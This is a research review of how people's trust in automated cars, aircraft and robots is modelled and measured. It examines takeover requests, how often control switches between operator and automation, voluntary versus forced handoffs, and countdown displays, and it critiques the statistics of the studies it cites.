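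Liu and colleagues found two groups among 138 people in their online study, 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical". The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster when the car braked badly. Using a separate model for each group reduced the error in predicting trust by about 30 per cent. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style helped much less, and sometimes made predictions worse. But the researchers assigned people to groups using ratings from the whole drive. A car would have to classify a new driver from the first few ratings, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

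Taken together, these results support asking a new user for a few early ratings rather than giving them a personality test.

### Uses, and where the models fail

The main use of these models is to let a system respond to its user's trust. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) suggests that a car could give more warning before a takeover to a driver who trusts it too much. A robot could also explain or apologise when its estimate of someone's trust falls unexpectedly.

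In experiments, some systems already account for people's trust when choosing what to do. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with a drone that advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The drone used the beta model to choose its advice. Its planning software included a bonus for gaining trust, and this bonus was largest early in the mission.

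The bonus did not depend on whether the person's trust was already too high. To calibrate trust, a system would need a target based on its own reliability and a penalty for trust that is above or below it. The beta model's average error was also larger here, at 0.127, so the drone's estimate of a person's trust could easily have been wrong.

New situations are a serious problem for these estimates of trust. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant, but a car may be excellent on a clear motorway and poor at roadworks. Suppose the person in the worked example sees 100 successes on the motorway. The model then predicts trust of 0.96 on every type of road, and one failure at the first roadworks lowers it only to 0.93. After that failure, a sensible driver would trust the car much less at roadworks and about as much as before on the motorway. Separate counts for each type of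 road would allow for this, but each count would be based on less data.

It is also unclear what counts as one success in a car. Drones on a surveillance task give a right or wrong answer every few seconds, but ten quiet minutes on a motorway could count as one success, or ten, or none if the driver was reading messages and saw nothing. The choice changes how quickly predicted trust recovers, so any study that applies the beta model to driving should repeat its analysis with different definitions of success.

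The beta model's error was larger when ratings were sparse, at 0.059 with a rating after every second trial and 0.085 with one after every 25 trials. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) address this by estimating a range for trust instead of a single number. The range narrows when the driver gives a rating or switches the automation on or off. Among 20 drivers, their method predicted use of the automation up to a minute ahead better than a particle filter, a standard probabilistic method. The automation made no errors in this experiment, so the results do not show how well the method works when there are failures or takeover requests.

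The beta model has no separate input for a takeover request, so a researcher has to count it as a success or a failure. Either choice ignores some of the evidence, because a request is evidence both that the car gives good warnings and that it has limits. One solution, found in earlier models, is to treat more kinds of event separately. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models a robot clearing a table, and treats a person's intervention separately from the robot's successes and failures in its effect on trust. A 2021 model of Level 3 driving by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues has separate inputs for true alarms, false alarms and misses.

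Another solution is to run two beta models, one for whether the car copes and one for whether it warns the driver when it can't. Suppose the coping model starts at a = 12 and b = 3, the warning model starts at a = b = 0.75, and every event has a weight of 1. A timely takeover request at a real limit adds 1 to b in the coping model, which lowers that estimate from 80 to 75 per cent. It also adds 1 to a in the warning model, which raises that estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. Both changes match those in the earlier roadworks example. To fit both models, researchers would need to ask drivers about coping and warning separately.

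## Setting how often control changes hands and who decides

Designers of a system that trades control between a person and automation can choose how often handovers happen and whether the operator or the software makes them. Both choices could affect trust, because each handover interrupts the operator and may reveal something about the automation. Much of the early research on frequency comes from cockpit simulations in the 1990s, in which researchers measured people's performance and workload but not their trust.

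### Why researchers wanted automation to cycle

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had linked errors in highly automated aircraft to pilots who lost track of what the aircraft was doing or had trouble going back to manual control. One proposed remedy was to return tasks to the pilot from time to time, which would keep the pilot involved and in practice. The automation could take over again when workload peaked. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues suggested in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1991) that pilots would be more likely to lose skills if automation ran for long periods than if it alternated with manual control in short cycles.

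Each switch of control might itself burden the pilot, and Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, described how this burden could set off further switches. Suppose the software automates a task whenever the pilot is overloaded. The pilot's workload falls, so the software returns the task. The effort of resuming it then overloads the pilot again, and the software takes the task back. Scallen and colleagues thought pilots might find this so distracting that they would turn the automation off.

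### Ten-minute and fifteen-second cycles

Parasuraman and colleagues tested the idea on 24 young adults, none of them pilots. The participants did three simulated flight tasks at once, keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching engine gauges and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. Each half-hour session had three ten-minute periods, and participants did everything by hand in the first and last. In the middle period, the software did one of the three tasks for 18 participants, with a different task automated for each group of six. The other six had no automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task in that period. Everyone completed four sessions over two days.

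When the software did one task, people performed 12.5 per cent better on the others on average. The gain was consistently reliable only in the first session. Returning to manual control did not significantly worsen performance on any measure, and people did slightly better after the automated period than before it.

Participants were improving throughout, and the three periods always came in the same order, so practice may explain part of the first-session gain and could have hidden a small decline in performance caused by returning to manual control. The group without automation could have shown how much people improve from practice alone, but the researchers saw no need for a closer comparison once they had found no decline. They also averaged performance over ten minutes, so poor performance in the first 20 seconds would hardly have changed the result.

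Scallen and colleagues tested much shorter cycles. Six pilots, with an average of 3,708 flying hours, did a similar set of three tasks in nine five-minute trials. The tracking task switched between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. On the shortest cycle, control changed hands about 20 times in a trial.

The pilots tracked most accurately on the 15-second cycle, and significantly better than on the 60-second one. According to the paper's abstract, very short cycles disrupt performance, but these results suggest the opposite. Cycle length made no difference in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. Error must therefore have built up later in the longer manual spells, and pilots on the shortest cycle gave the task back to the automation before that could happen.

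The pilots may have worked harder to achieve this accuracy. They reported somewhat more time pressure and mental effort on the shortest cycle, although neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level (p = .06 and .08). The five pilots who completed the final questionnaire found the switching moderately distracting on the whole, and were only moderately able to tell the three cycle lengths apart. Three of them said that they could not track at their best straight after an automated period.

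Five-minute trials with six pilots cannot show whether people would tolerate such frequent switching for a whole flight. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013), a member of the team, still calls cycling a problematic long-term strategy because of the burden of each handover, though he thinks it could work if the transitions became completely smooth.

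These studies provide little evidence about trust, even indirectly, because the switches followed a timetable and so told operators nothing about what the automation could do. A takeover request does give operators such information, and trust tends to dip after one. If trust needs two minutes to recover, requests one minute apart would keep it low even if none of them reduced it permanently. The next section covers Hecht's direct comparison of 0, 4 and 10 takeover requests.

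### How a switching rule prevents rapid flipping

Suppose a pilot's workload is 80 out of 100 when tracking by hand and 55 when the software does the tracking. If the software takes the task whenever workload is above 70 and returns it whenever workload is below 70, control will flip back and forth indefinitely.

Separate thresholds for taking and returning the task keep control from switching back and forth repeatedly. For example, the software might take the task when the pilot's workload rises above 70 and return it only when workload falls below 40. Taking over lowers the pilot's workload to 55, so the software keeps the task. When the flight later gets easier and workload drops just below 40, the pilot gets the task back. This raises workload to about 65, which is too low to trigger the automation again.

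The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the change in workload that the switch causes, which is 25 points here. With thresholds of 70 and 50, the pilot would get the task back when workload fell just below 50, but workload would then jump to almost 75 and the pilot would lose the task again. But a wide gap can leave the pilot with little to do for longer than necessary.

Scallen and colleagues proposed a minimum time between switches of the same task. This works when a switch is optional, but a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle has to hand over control even if it started driving only 20 seconds ago. It could then wait longer before offering to drive again.

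A rule can also require a problem to persist before the software takes over. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a report for NASA, tested this with 18 students. Their main task was to control the water levels in two reservoirs, but they also watched four gauges that the software could take over. The software acted as soon as performance passed a threshold under one rule, and only if performance kept getting worse over two screen updates under the other. Participants scored more points under the slower rule (1,577 against 1,377). However, they earned nothing for gauges that the software reset, so any rule that left them in control for longer had an advantage. When Montgomery rescored the results to remove this advantage, the difference was no longer significant.

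The most general solution is to assign each switch a penalty and to switch only when the expected benefit is greater. Suppose a car leaves one set of roadworks and there is another a kilometre ahead. At 100 km/h, the car could drive itself for 36 seconds, but this would require two handovers. If a designer judges that each handover cancels out the benefit of one minute of automated driving, the car should offer to drive only if it can do so for more than two minutes.

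### A worked case from August 2026

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives a mathematical rule for when to switch control between a human and a machine. Whichever one is in control, a penalty builds up over time, which can include errors and energy use. Each switch adds a penalty h for the human and a penalty a for the machine if both take part in it. The rule selects the course with the lowest total penalty over the period ahead.

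In the paper's test, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2. The paper multiplies both by a number that depends on how far the system is from its target. This example sets that number to 1, so an agreed handover adds a penalty of 0.5. The human should hand over control only if machine control is expected to reduce later penalties by more than 0.5, and the same threshold applies to an agreed return to the human. Otherwise, whoever has control keeps it.

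The human can also take control without the machine's agreement. In the model, this carries a penalty of only 0.3 but succeeds with probability p, which represents how readily the person intervenes. The attempt is worthwhile if p times the expected reduction in penalty is greater than 0.3. That reduction has to be more than 0.43 when p is 0.7, but more than 1 when p is 0.3, which makes an agreed handover the better option at the lower value of p. The thresholds for giving and taking control can therefore differ, and they depend on the operator as well as the machine. Banik and Hovakimyan note that trust, workload and the importance of the task influence p, but their model does not represent these separately.

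The test of the rule used 1,000 simulated three-second runs of a drone moving to a target height. A second controller stood in for the human, correcting errors faster but at a higher cost.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Human" always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Single error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
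| New rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The new rule cost 6 per cent less than constant human control and 11 per cent less than constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match its results.

The test also does not show that the rule prevents rapid flipping, because the single-threshold rule switched about half as often. The drone was settling towards its target, so its error probably crossed the threshold about once and stayed below it. A better test would keep the error close to the threshold, for example by adding gusts of wind.

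Letting operators decide when to switch may lead to fewer switches without an added rule, because people seem to need a clear advantage before they switch, as Gao and Lee's model of the plant data suggested.

### Operators who choose, and operators who don't

In an earlier experiment with the reservoirs and gauges, Montgomery tested five ways of switching control on 17 students. In one, the students decided when to automate the gauges. In the other four, the software automated the gauges when performance fell. These four differed in whether the software measured performance on the reservoirs alone or on all the tasks together, and in whether the student or the software decided when to go back to manual control.

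The students who decided for themselves rarely lost track of whether they or the software were handling the gauges. They pressed a gauge key by mistake on 1.4 per cent of the screen updates during which the software was in charge, compared with 6.1 per cent when the software only switched the automation on and 9.4 per cent when it switched it both on and off. But they also caught fewer of the gauge events, 86 per cent compared with 93 to 95 per cent when the software judged performance on all the tasks. Control of the reservoirs was about the same under all five methods.

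Montgomery suspected that the mistakes happened because the software told people about a switch only after making it. In the experiment with 18 students, the software signalled when to switch in either direction, and the student pressed the key. Mistakes were no more common than when the software switched the automation on by itself. This suggests that pressing a key is enough to keep people aware of who has control, even when the software chooses the moment. The evidence is indirect, though, because that experiment did not include fully automatic switching in both directions.

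Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues separated the effect of choosing when to switch from the effect of switching in another NASA study, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In one of their two experiments, students could press the space bar to automate a tracking task for ten seconds. Each had a partner who received the same switches at the same times but could not control them. The analysis covered 36 people.

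The students who chose when to use the automation reported a workload of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for their partners (p = .016). They also made larger errors on a fuel task they were doing at the same time (p = .002). Both groups had the same amount of automation, so the extra load seems to have come from deciding when to use it. Students who switched more often also tracked less accurately, but switching may not have caused this, because people who track badly have more reason to switch to automation.

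In the other experiment, scalp electrodes measured students' engagement, and the software used this to decide when to switch the tracking task. These students performed no better than partners who received the same switches regardless of their own brain activity. They reported a lower workload (58.6) than the students with the space bar, but those students were in a separate experiment.

The space bar probably made choosing look more tiring than it has to be, because each press gave only ten seconds of automation and a busy student had to keep deciding. In Hancock's experiment with 12 pilots, the computer found and identified targets, and then either the pilot or the computer released the weapon. That decision came up only about once a minute. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves, perhaps because they didn't have to check what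 the computer was firing at. Keeping a decision does not always add to a person's workload, and may reduce it if the alternative is supervising the machine.

Neither NASA report measured trust in the automation. They show that choice can help people keep track of who has control but can also take effort. A separate study is needed to find out how choice affects trust.

### Voluntary and forced handoffs among Army aviators

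*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation study for the US Army that measured trust. The 24 aviators, who averaged 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once: tracking, fuel management, radio calls and watching for warning lights. The software could take over any of these tasks. It estimated workload from the combination of tasks under way, without physiological measurements.

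Under voluntary handoff, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task, or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. Under forced handoff, the software made the change and the aviator could not start or reverse it. The team combined each method with two displays. The transparent display showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, and gave the aviator some control over how the software made its decisions. The opaque display left all this out. Every aviator completed one ten-minute session in each of the four conditions.

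The team measured trust with a two-part questionnaire, the share of time on automation, and how much the aviators looked at each task while the software was doing it. They first adjusted all of these for each person's general tendency to trust automation. When they tested the measures together, handoff method had a significant effect (p = .002, effect size .34 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the display did not (p = .098). Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs improve the calibration of trust.

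The separate measures support that conclusion much less strongly. The table averages results across the two displays, and the p-values include a correction for testing several measures.

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, system performance (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.19 | .404 |
| Questionnaire, understanding (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 5.08 | .886 |
| Share of time on automation | 0.10 | 0.12 | .475 |
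| Gaze on automated fuel task | 25.6% | 13.0% | .049 |
| Gaze on automated radio task | 17.1% | 11.9% | .101 |
| Gaze on automated warning lights | 6.2% | 2.8% | .153 |
| Gaze on automated tracking task | 11.6% | 10.1% | .638 |

Only gaze on the fuel task differed significantly, and only barely. All four gaze averages were lower under voluntary handoff, which probably explains the result of the combined test. The aviators did not report trusting the system more. The test of reliance found no significant difference, although the report's discussion says that voluntary handoffs increased it. Even a significant difference would mean little, because under forced handoff the software decided how much automation each aviator used.

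The conclusion about trust therefore assumes that aviators watch less because they trust more, but there are other explanations. An aviator who has just handed over the fuel task knows that the software has it, while one whose tasks change hands without consent may have to check the screen to find out. The team's comprehension tests, which included a question about which tasks had recently been automated, fit this explanation. Average scores were 0.84 out of 1 under voluntary handoff and 0.64 under forced handoff. Aviators in the forced sessions may also have watched the fuel because it could become their job again at any moment.

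Even if the aviators did trust the system more, the study could not show that their trust was better calibrated. The team set the automation to score about 80 per cent on three of the tasks and 85 per cent on tracking in all four conditions. Because the automation's ability never changed, the results cannot show whether trust would have changed with it. The team also did not compare trust with the actual scores, so watching the automation less might have been a sensible response to a score of 80 per cent, or it might have been overtrust.

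A test of calibration would vary the automation's score, for example 60 per cent in some sessions and 95 per cent in others. If voluntary handoff improves calibration, aviators who can choose whether to hand over control should match their trust more closely to the score. Forecasting questions like those suggested earlier for drivers would show whether that trust was too high or too low.

The report's advice on displays needs even more caution. It recommends the opaque display for normal operations, on the grounds that the transparent one raised workload and reduced awareness. Yet in its table of averages, the aviators multitasked more efficiently with the transparent display and did slightly better at spotting warning lights. They also predicted events much more accurately, scoring 0.63 out of 1 compared with 0.29. The main exception was comprehension, which was better with the opaque display.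 These figures make it hard to justify hiding the information.

### When the system should decide

There is a reasonable but limited case for letting operators decide when control changes hands. Deciding helps them keep track of who has control, and the Army aviators checked the automation less when the decision was theirs. But deciding takes attention, and an operator who urgently needs help may have none to spare.

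Operators may also ask for help too late or not at all. In Montgomery's experiment with 17 students, those who decided for themselves when to use automation did not use more of it as the main task became harder, whereas the software's rules did increase its use. The scoring system discouraged automation, which may partly explain the students' choices, but Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and Moray and by Riley in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control. A suggestion from the software is a useful compromise because operators don't have to monitor their own workload. People may also be more willing to accept a suggestion when they are busy, as Ranes and colleagues found.

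Asking for consent also takes time. If a car detects a limit seven seconds ahead and the driver needs about four seconds to take control, the average in the Iowa study, the driver has only about three seconds to decide. If the car cannot continue safely, it has to tell the driver to take over rather than ask, and it needs a safe way to stop if the driver does not.

The Army results may not apply to takeover requests of this kind. The software in that study moved tasks to manage workload, and aviators using the opaque display could not see why. A driver who looks up and sees traffic cones knows the reason for the handover and may mind it less. In a car, the findings on voluntary handoff apply more directly to optional changes, such as switching the automation back on.

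Emergencies are the clearest case for forced switching. Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's argument that forced switching can be vital for safety when an operator is incapacitated or slow to respond. Vogl and colleagues recommend making voluntary handoff the default and keeping forced switching for cases such as avoiding a collision. They also recommend giving the pilot a clear explanation of any forced switch and a quick way to take control back.

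A system that asks for consent also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If the automation offers to take over a task it can do safely, it may be reasonable for it to go ahead after a few seconds of silence. When it tries to hand a task back, silence should never count as acceptance, because the person may be asleep.

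## Making handovers predictable, and whether that helps

A driver can know in advance what the car cannot do, when the next handover will come, or both. She might know from the manual that the car always hands over at roadworks, and from a dashboard countdown that four minutes of automated driving are left. If she has read the manual but has no countdown, she may still be in the middle of a message when the cones appear. A countdown alone gets her ready on time, but she does not know why she has to take over.

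A driver's knowledge of the car's limits is directly relevant to how well she calibrates her trust in it. Knowing when the next handover will happen mainly helps her plan. It improves her understanding of the car only if she connects the handover with its cause.

### Knowing what the car cannot do

The second Ulm experiment, published with the first in 2019, tested whether an explanation given in advance protects trust when something goes wrong. Its 47 participants (average age 27) sat in a car that drove itself along a simulated motorway, this time without takeover requests. They played Angry Birds on a tablet, and once a minute a beep prompted them to look at the road and touch the steering wheel. For 23 of them, the car malfunctioned partway through the drive.

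Before practising, about half the participants learned that large white reflective surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors, and that the car would then go into a safe mode. They also experienced one such malfunction while practising. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Before | Malfunction or normal driving | Next rating |
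|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no explanation (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, explanation and practice (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, no explanation (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, explanation and practice (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Among people given no explanation, trust fell by 0.47 points at the malfunction and then almost fully recovered, a significant dip (p = .039). Among those given an explanation, it fell by only 0.08, and the dip was not significant (p = .199). Trust fell slightly more, by 0.12, among people who had the explanation but no malfunction. On these averages, the malfunction caused no extra loss of trust among people who knew about it beforehand.

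However, a significant dip in one group and a non-significant dip in another do not show that the two groups differ. The Ulm researchers tested each group separately, but their averages and test statistics allow a rough direct comparison. Measured as the distance between the middle rating and the average of the ratings on either side, the dip was about 0.45 points without an explanation and 0.12 with one. The difference of roughly 0.33 points has a p-value of about .14, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a dip 0.12 points larger with an explanation to one 0.77 points smaller. The result is promising, but groups of 11 and 12 people are too small to establish that an explanation reduces the dip.

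The experiment also combined an explanation with a practice malfunction, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. In the first Ulm experiment, everyone had practised with a malfunction without hearing the reason for it, and trust still fell when the car malfunctioned again. Practice alone does not seem to prevent a dip in trust, though the comparison is loose because the first experiment also included takeover requests.

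Manufacturers may worry that describing a car's faults will put people off before they have used it. After practice, average trust was 5.19 among people who had the explanation and 5.33 among the rest, not a significant difference (p = .630). But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.72 points lower with the explanation to 0.44 points higher, so the experiment cannot rule out an initial loss of trust larger than the dip the explanation was supposed to prevent.

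The missing dip also doesn't show that anyone's trust was well calibrated. The explanation gave a cause for malfunctions but, as far as the published description shows, no frequency. Someone who expected one malfunction in a year of driving should trust the car less after meeting one in the first half-hour, while someone who expected one on every trip has no reason to. Asked afterwards how far they had expected a malfunction, the people with the explanation averaged 3.82, near the middle of the scale, and those without it averaged 2.39. So even the first group can't have been very sure of a malfunction, and some of them perhaps should have lowered their trust ratings.

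A single overall rating would also miss the most important change. A driver who has understood the explanation should trust the car less beside a white lorry and about as much as before everywhere else. That would improve the resolution of her trust, but her average level of trust might barely change.

In 2018, Körber, Prasch and Bengler explained takeover requests to drivers after they had taken over. The drivers felt that they understood the car better, but did not trust it significantly more. The explanations may still have helped. A driver who learns that temporary lane markings caused the handover can lower her expectations of the car only at roadworks. Without the explanation, she might have trusted it less on every road.

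Information given in advance can also mislead people. In another experiment from the same year, Körber, Baseler and Bengler found that what people had heard about a car's trustworthiness affected how much they trusted it while using it. An advertisement that exaggerates what the car can do presumably affects trust in the same way as an accurate manual.

### Knowing when the next handover will come

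A system can count down only to a handover it can foresee. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener divide handovers to the driver into scheduled, imminent and driver-initiated ones. A motorway exit is scheduled, because the system knows about it from the start of the trip. Faded lane markings that the car discovers as it reaches them lead to an imminent handover, which the system can't count down to. Driver-initiated handovers are the most predictable for the driver, which may partly explain why Army aviators checked the automation less when they decided on handoffs themselves.

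*The Effects of a Predictive HMI and Different Transition Frequencies on Acceptance* (Hecht, Kratzert and Bengler, 2020; HMI stands for human-machine interface) reports the fullest test of a countdown, which also varied how often control changed hands. The researchers tested 42 people in a moving-seat simulator in Munich and analysed data from 33, whose average age was 29. They excluded two people because of motion sickness and seven because of technical trouble with the eye tracker. Each person made three trips of about 15 minutes through the same simulated city, one with no takeover requests, one with four and one with ten. The researchers varied the order of the trips.

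While the car drove itself, participants could do whatever they liked. Most looked out of the window, chatted, used their phones or read magazines. For 18 of them, the instrument panel behind the steering wheel showed how much automated driving remained, in steps from "more than 7 minutes" down to "more than 30 seconds". They also heard warnings 28, 14 and 7 seconds before each limit. The other 15 had no countdown and heard only one warning, 7 seconds before the limit. Both groups could read the reason for each request on the panel.

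With more requests, workload rose, and usability scores and acceptance fell. Request frequency accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in workload from trip to trip and about 50 per cent of the variation in acceptance. Even four requests had a significant effect on both.

| | No requests | Four requests | Ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability with countdown | 87.1 | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| Usability without countdown | 88.2 | 78.0 | 75.2 |
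| Share of people who liked this trip best | 55% | 42% | 3% |

The countdown did not offset these drawbacks. It had no significant effect on workload (p = .809) or acceptance (p = .695). With four requests, usability was 5.6 points higher with the countdown, but the scores without it varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

Trust did not change significantly with the number of requests (p = .125), as Hecht and colleagues had predicted. This is the most direct evidence that frequent requests leave trust intact, but it is weaker than it looks because they measured trust with only one question after each trip. That measure can reveal a lasting loss of trust but not whiplash, because a brief dip like the one in the first Ulm experiment could have ended before participants answered.

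The result is also ambiguous evidence about calibration. All three trips followed the same streets, so a car that needed help in ten places was less capable than one that needed none, but every request came in time. If a single trust rating stays level, lower trust in the car's driving may have offset higher trust in its warnings, or neither may have changed.

Trips with more takeover requests also involved more manual driving. Automated driving took up nearly 16 minutes of the trip without requests, but only 8 to 10 minutes of the trip with ten. Some of the extra workload must have come from the driving itself, and some from switching the automation back on, which worked only at 30 km/h or below and sometimes made the car sway. Separating the effect of interruptions would require comparing ten short spells of manual driving with one long spell of the same total length.

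The two groups also differed in the warning sounds they heard and in how long the car drove itself. On the trip with ten requests, people with the countdown had about 8 minutes of automated driving and the others had about 10. That is about 12 seconds less per request, which suggests that many drivers with the countdown took over at one of the two extra warnings instead of waiting for the last. They got more notice but about a fifth less automated driving. A fairer test would have given both groups the same sounds.

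### Where the countdown appears

Drivers seem to have used the countdown for planning. They reported adapting their activities to the time remaining (average 5.77 on a scale from 1 to 7). Among the 27 people with usable eye-tracking data, those with the countdown looked at the instrument panel for longer, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .063).

Hecht and colleagues think the countdown failed to make the trips easier because it was in the wrong place. Drivers had to look up from a magazine or phone to see how much time was left, which was itself a small interruption. If they didn't look up in time, the first warning sound still came unexpectedly while they were reading.

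An earlier Munich experiment supports this explanation. In *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, Holländer and Pfleging (2018) put the display on the same screen as the activity. Their 24 participants, aged 21 to 64, each made three short drives on an empty motorway. They corrected an email, exchanged text messages or watched a video, on either a phone or a large screen in the centre of the car. After about 90 seconds, the car prompted them to take over and leave at the next exit. One drive had a shrinking bar beside the activity to show the distance remaining, another had a countdown in seconds, and the third had neither.

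The bar raised usability scores by an estimated 5 points out of 100 compared with no display (p = .028). Eighteen people liked the bar best, five preferred the countdown and one preferred no display. Several said they could follow the bar with their peripheral vision. Four had ignored the countdown, and two felt pressured by it. Workload was about the same in all three conditions, and reaction times did not differ significantly.

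Holländer and Pfleging also conclude that the chance to prepare improved people's driving after the handover, but their own test does not support this. The share of drives that met their standard for good driving was a little higher with a display, but with a p-value of 1, the difference is not evidence that the display helped. They did not measure trust. Their result shows that people like to see a handover coming, at least when it happens once after a minute and a half, and that the form and position of the display matter.

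Other studies have found similar results. Hecht and colleagues describe a truck simulator study by Richardson and colleagues in which displaying the remaining time or distance lowered workload and increased acceptance. Wandtner and colleagues found that drivers with a preview of upcoming handovers turned down more side tasks shortly before a handover, but didn't take over any better. Turning down a task is stronger evidence of planning than a questionnaire answer, because it shows that the driver used the information when she had something to lose.

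The countdown to a handover covers only the limits that the car can foresee, not malfunctions or limits that it fails to detect. A driver who plans around the countdown may see four minutes left and wrongly conclude that nothing can go wrong for four minutes. In the city experiment, people with the countdown looked at the road about as much as those without it (p = .494), so there is no sign that it made them careless. But the simulated car detected every limit it met, so they had no reason to learn caution.

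### When the countdown is wrong

The time until the next handover changes with the traffic. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020), in *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective*, studied a countdown to the next handover. Their 32 participants used a phone or tablet during two 20-minute drives, either all on a motorway or all in a city. Each drive had four automated stretches of 3 to 6 minutes, and on three of them the remaining time suddenly changed, for example from 2 minutes to 5. On one drive, the countdown display also had a symbol, modelled on a phone's signal-strength bars, showing how certain the estimate was.

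The symbol had no significant effect on trust, usability, acceptance or frustration. Twenty-one people preferred the display without it, and only six felt it helped them plan. Average trust was slightly higher with the symbol (4.38 versus 4.00 out of 5 on the motorway, and 3.94 versus 3.88 in the city), but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The symbol had little chance to help, because the researchers gave no instructions about it and it was at 100 per cent for 13 of the 17 minutes of automated driving. Half the participants did not notice that the time shown had both lengthened and shortened during each drive, which matters more than whether the symbol worked. Someone who sees five minutes on the panel and starts a video expects to have that long. If the time drops to two minutes without her noticing, the request will surprise her more than if she had never looked.

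A driver who is given a countdown must therefore also judge how far to believe it. A car could drive very well but predict poorly when the driver will next have to take over. If it hands over three minutes earlier than predicted, she learns something about its forecasts, but not necessarily about its steering. A general question about trust would mix the two. Everyone in this experiment had a countdown that jumped, so the experiment cannot show how the jumps affected trust without a comparison to a countdown that was always right.

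### Warnings in stages, and warnings that come with the problem

A system can also give notice in two steps, first asking the driver to watch the road and then, if necessary, to take over. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, compared this two-stage warning with a single takeover request in driving-simulator experiments. Drivers trusted the system more with two stages. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and worry, made a significant difference to how drivers responded to a countdown compared with a warning about content. The two people who felt pressured by the countdown in the 2018 experiment may not have been unusual.

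Qu and colleagues measured trust again four months later. It had risen during the experiment and then fallen, but it was still higher than before people first used the system. People may have forgotten some of their experience and drifted back towards their original opinion. Trust measured at the end of a session may therefore overstate the lasting effect of a good warning design.

Higher trust with two-stage warnings doesn't by itself show better calibration, because drivers may already have trusted the car too much with one-stage warnings. The same objection applies to the experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, in which trust was higher after errors with a warning than after errors without one.

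That study is about warnings and has little to do with predictability. The message "Warning: Please Brake" appeared only when the car was already following too closely and was less than 5 seconds from hitting the vehicle in front, so drivers could not plan around it. But it gave them evidence that the car had detected the danger, which may be why they rated it more highly.

The questionnaires from before and after the session reveal more about calibration, because some questions were about particular conditions. About 40 per cent of participants agreed beforehand that they would let the car drive in bad weather, but only about 10 per cent agreed afterwards. Correa-Jullian and colleagues had varied the traffic and the warnings, not the weather. Participants seem to have trusted the car less in bad weather because of a problem with its following distance, although they had not seen it drive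 in those conditions. This may be a reasonable inference, since a car that follows too closely on a dry road is unlikely to do better in fog. It may also be poor resolution, with one fault lowering trust in everything. A researcher would need to know how the car performs in bad weather to tell which.

### How much notice is enough

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, describes an inverted-U relation between how much notice a driver gets and how well the takeover goes. A driver who gets less time than she needs takes over badly or not at all. More notice makes takeovers safer and more comfortable up to a point, after which extra seconds add little to safety and make the handover less efficient and more annoying.

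The review divides the notice into two parts:

notice = time the driver needs to take control + a buffer

In the studies that the review compares, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take control. Researchers recommended enough notice to leave a further 6-second buffer for understanding the scene and steadying the car. A driver who needs 3 seconds to take control would therefore get 9 seconds' notice. At 100 km/h the car covers 250 metres in that time, so it must detect the roadworks from at least that far away.

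Average takeover times are a poor guide to how much notice drivers need because the times vary so much. The mean times in one meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. If every driver got the average total of 8.65 seconds, someone who needed 8 would have only 0.65 seconds left to steady the car. Researchers have tested notice of 2 to 60 seconds and mostly recommended between 5 and 15. Experiments often use seven seconds, although some researchers doubt that it is enough. Preferences also vary, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

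The falling side of the curve has less evidence behind it. The review cites researchers who warn that drivers may think an early request is a false alarm and ignore it. Wintersberger and colleagues similarly argue that a driver who gets the message too early may choose her own moment to respond. She might, for example, go on reading until she can see the cones. But the curve itself is a proposal, based on the general pattern of results rather than fitted to data. Its vertical axis combines safety, driving quality and comfort, with no separate measure of trust.

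There is little evidence that trust follows the same curve. A request that comes long before any visible problem could make the car seem oversensitive, and the driver might then consider its warnings less reliable. But false alarms did not significantly lower average trust in the 2022 experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, although drivers who had not been told to expect errors might react more strongly.

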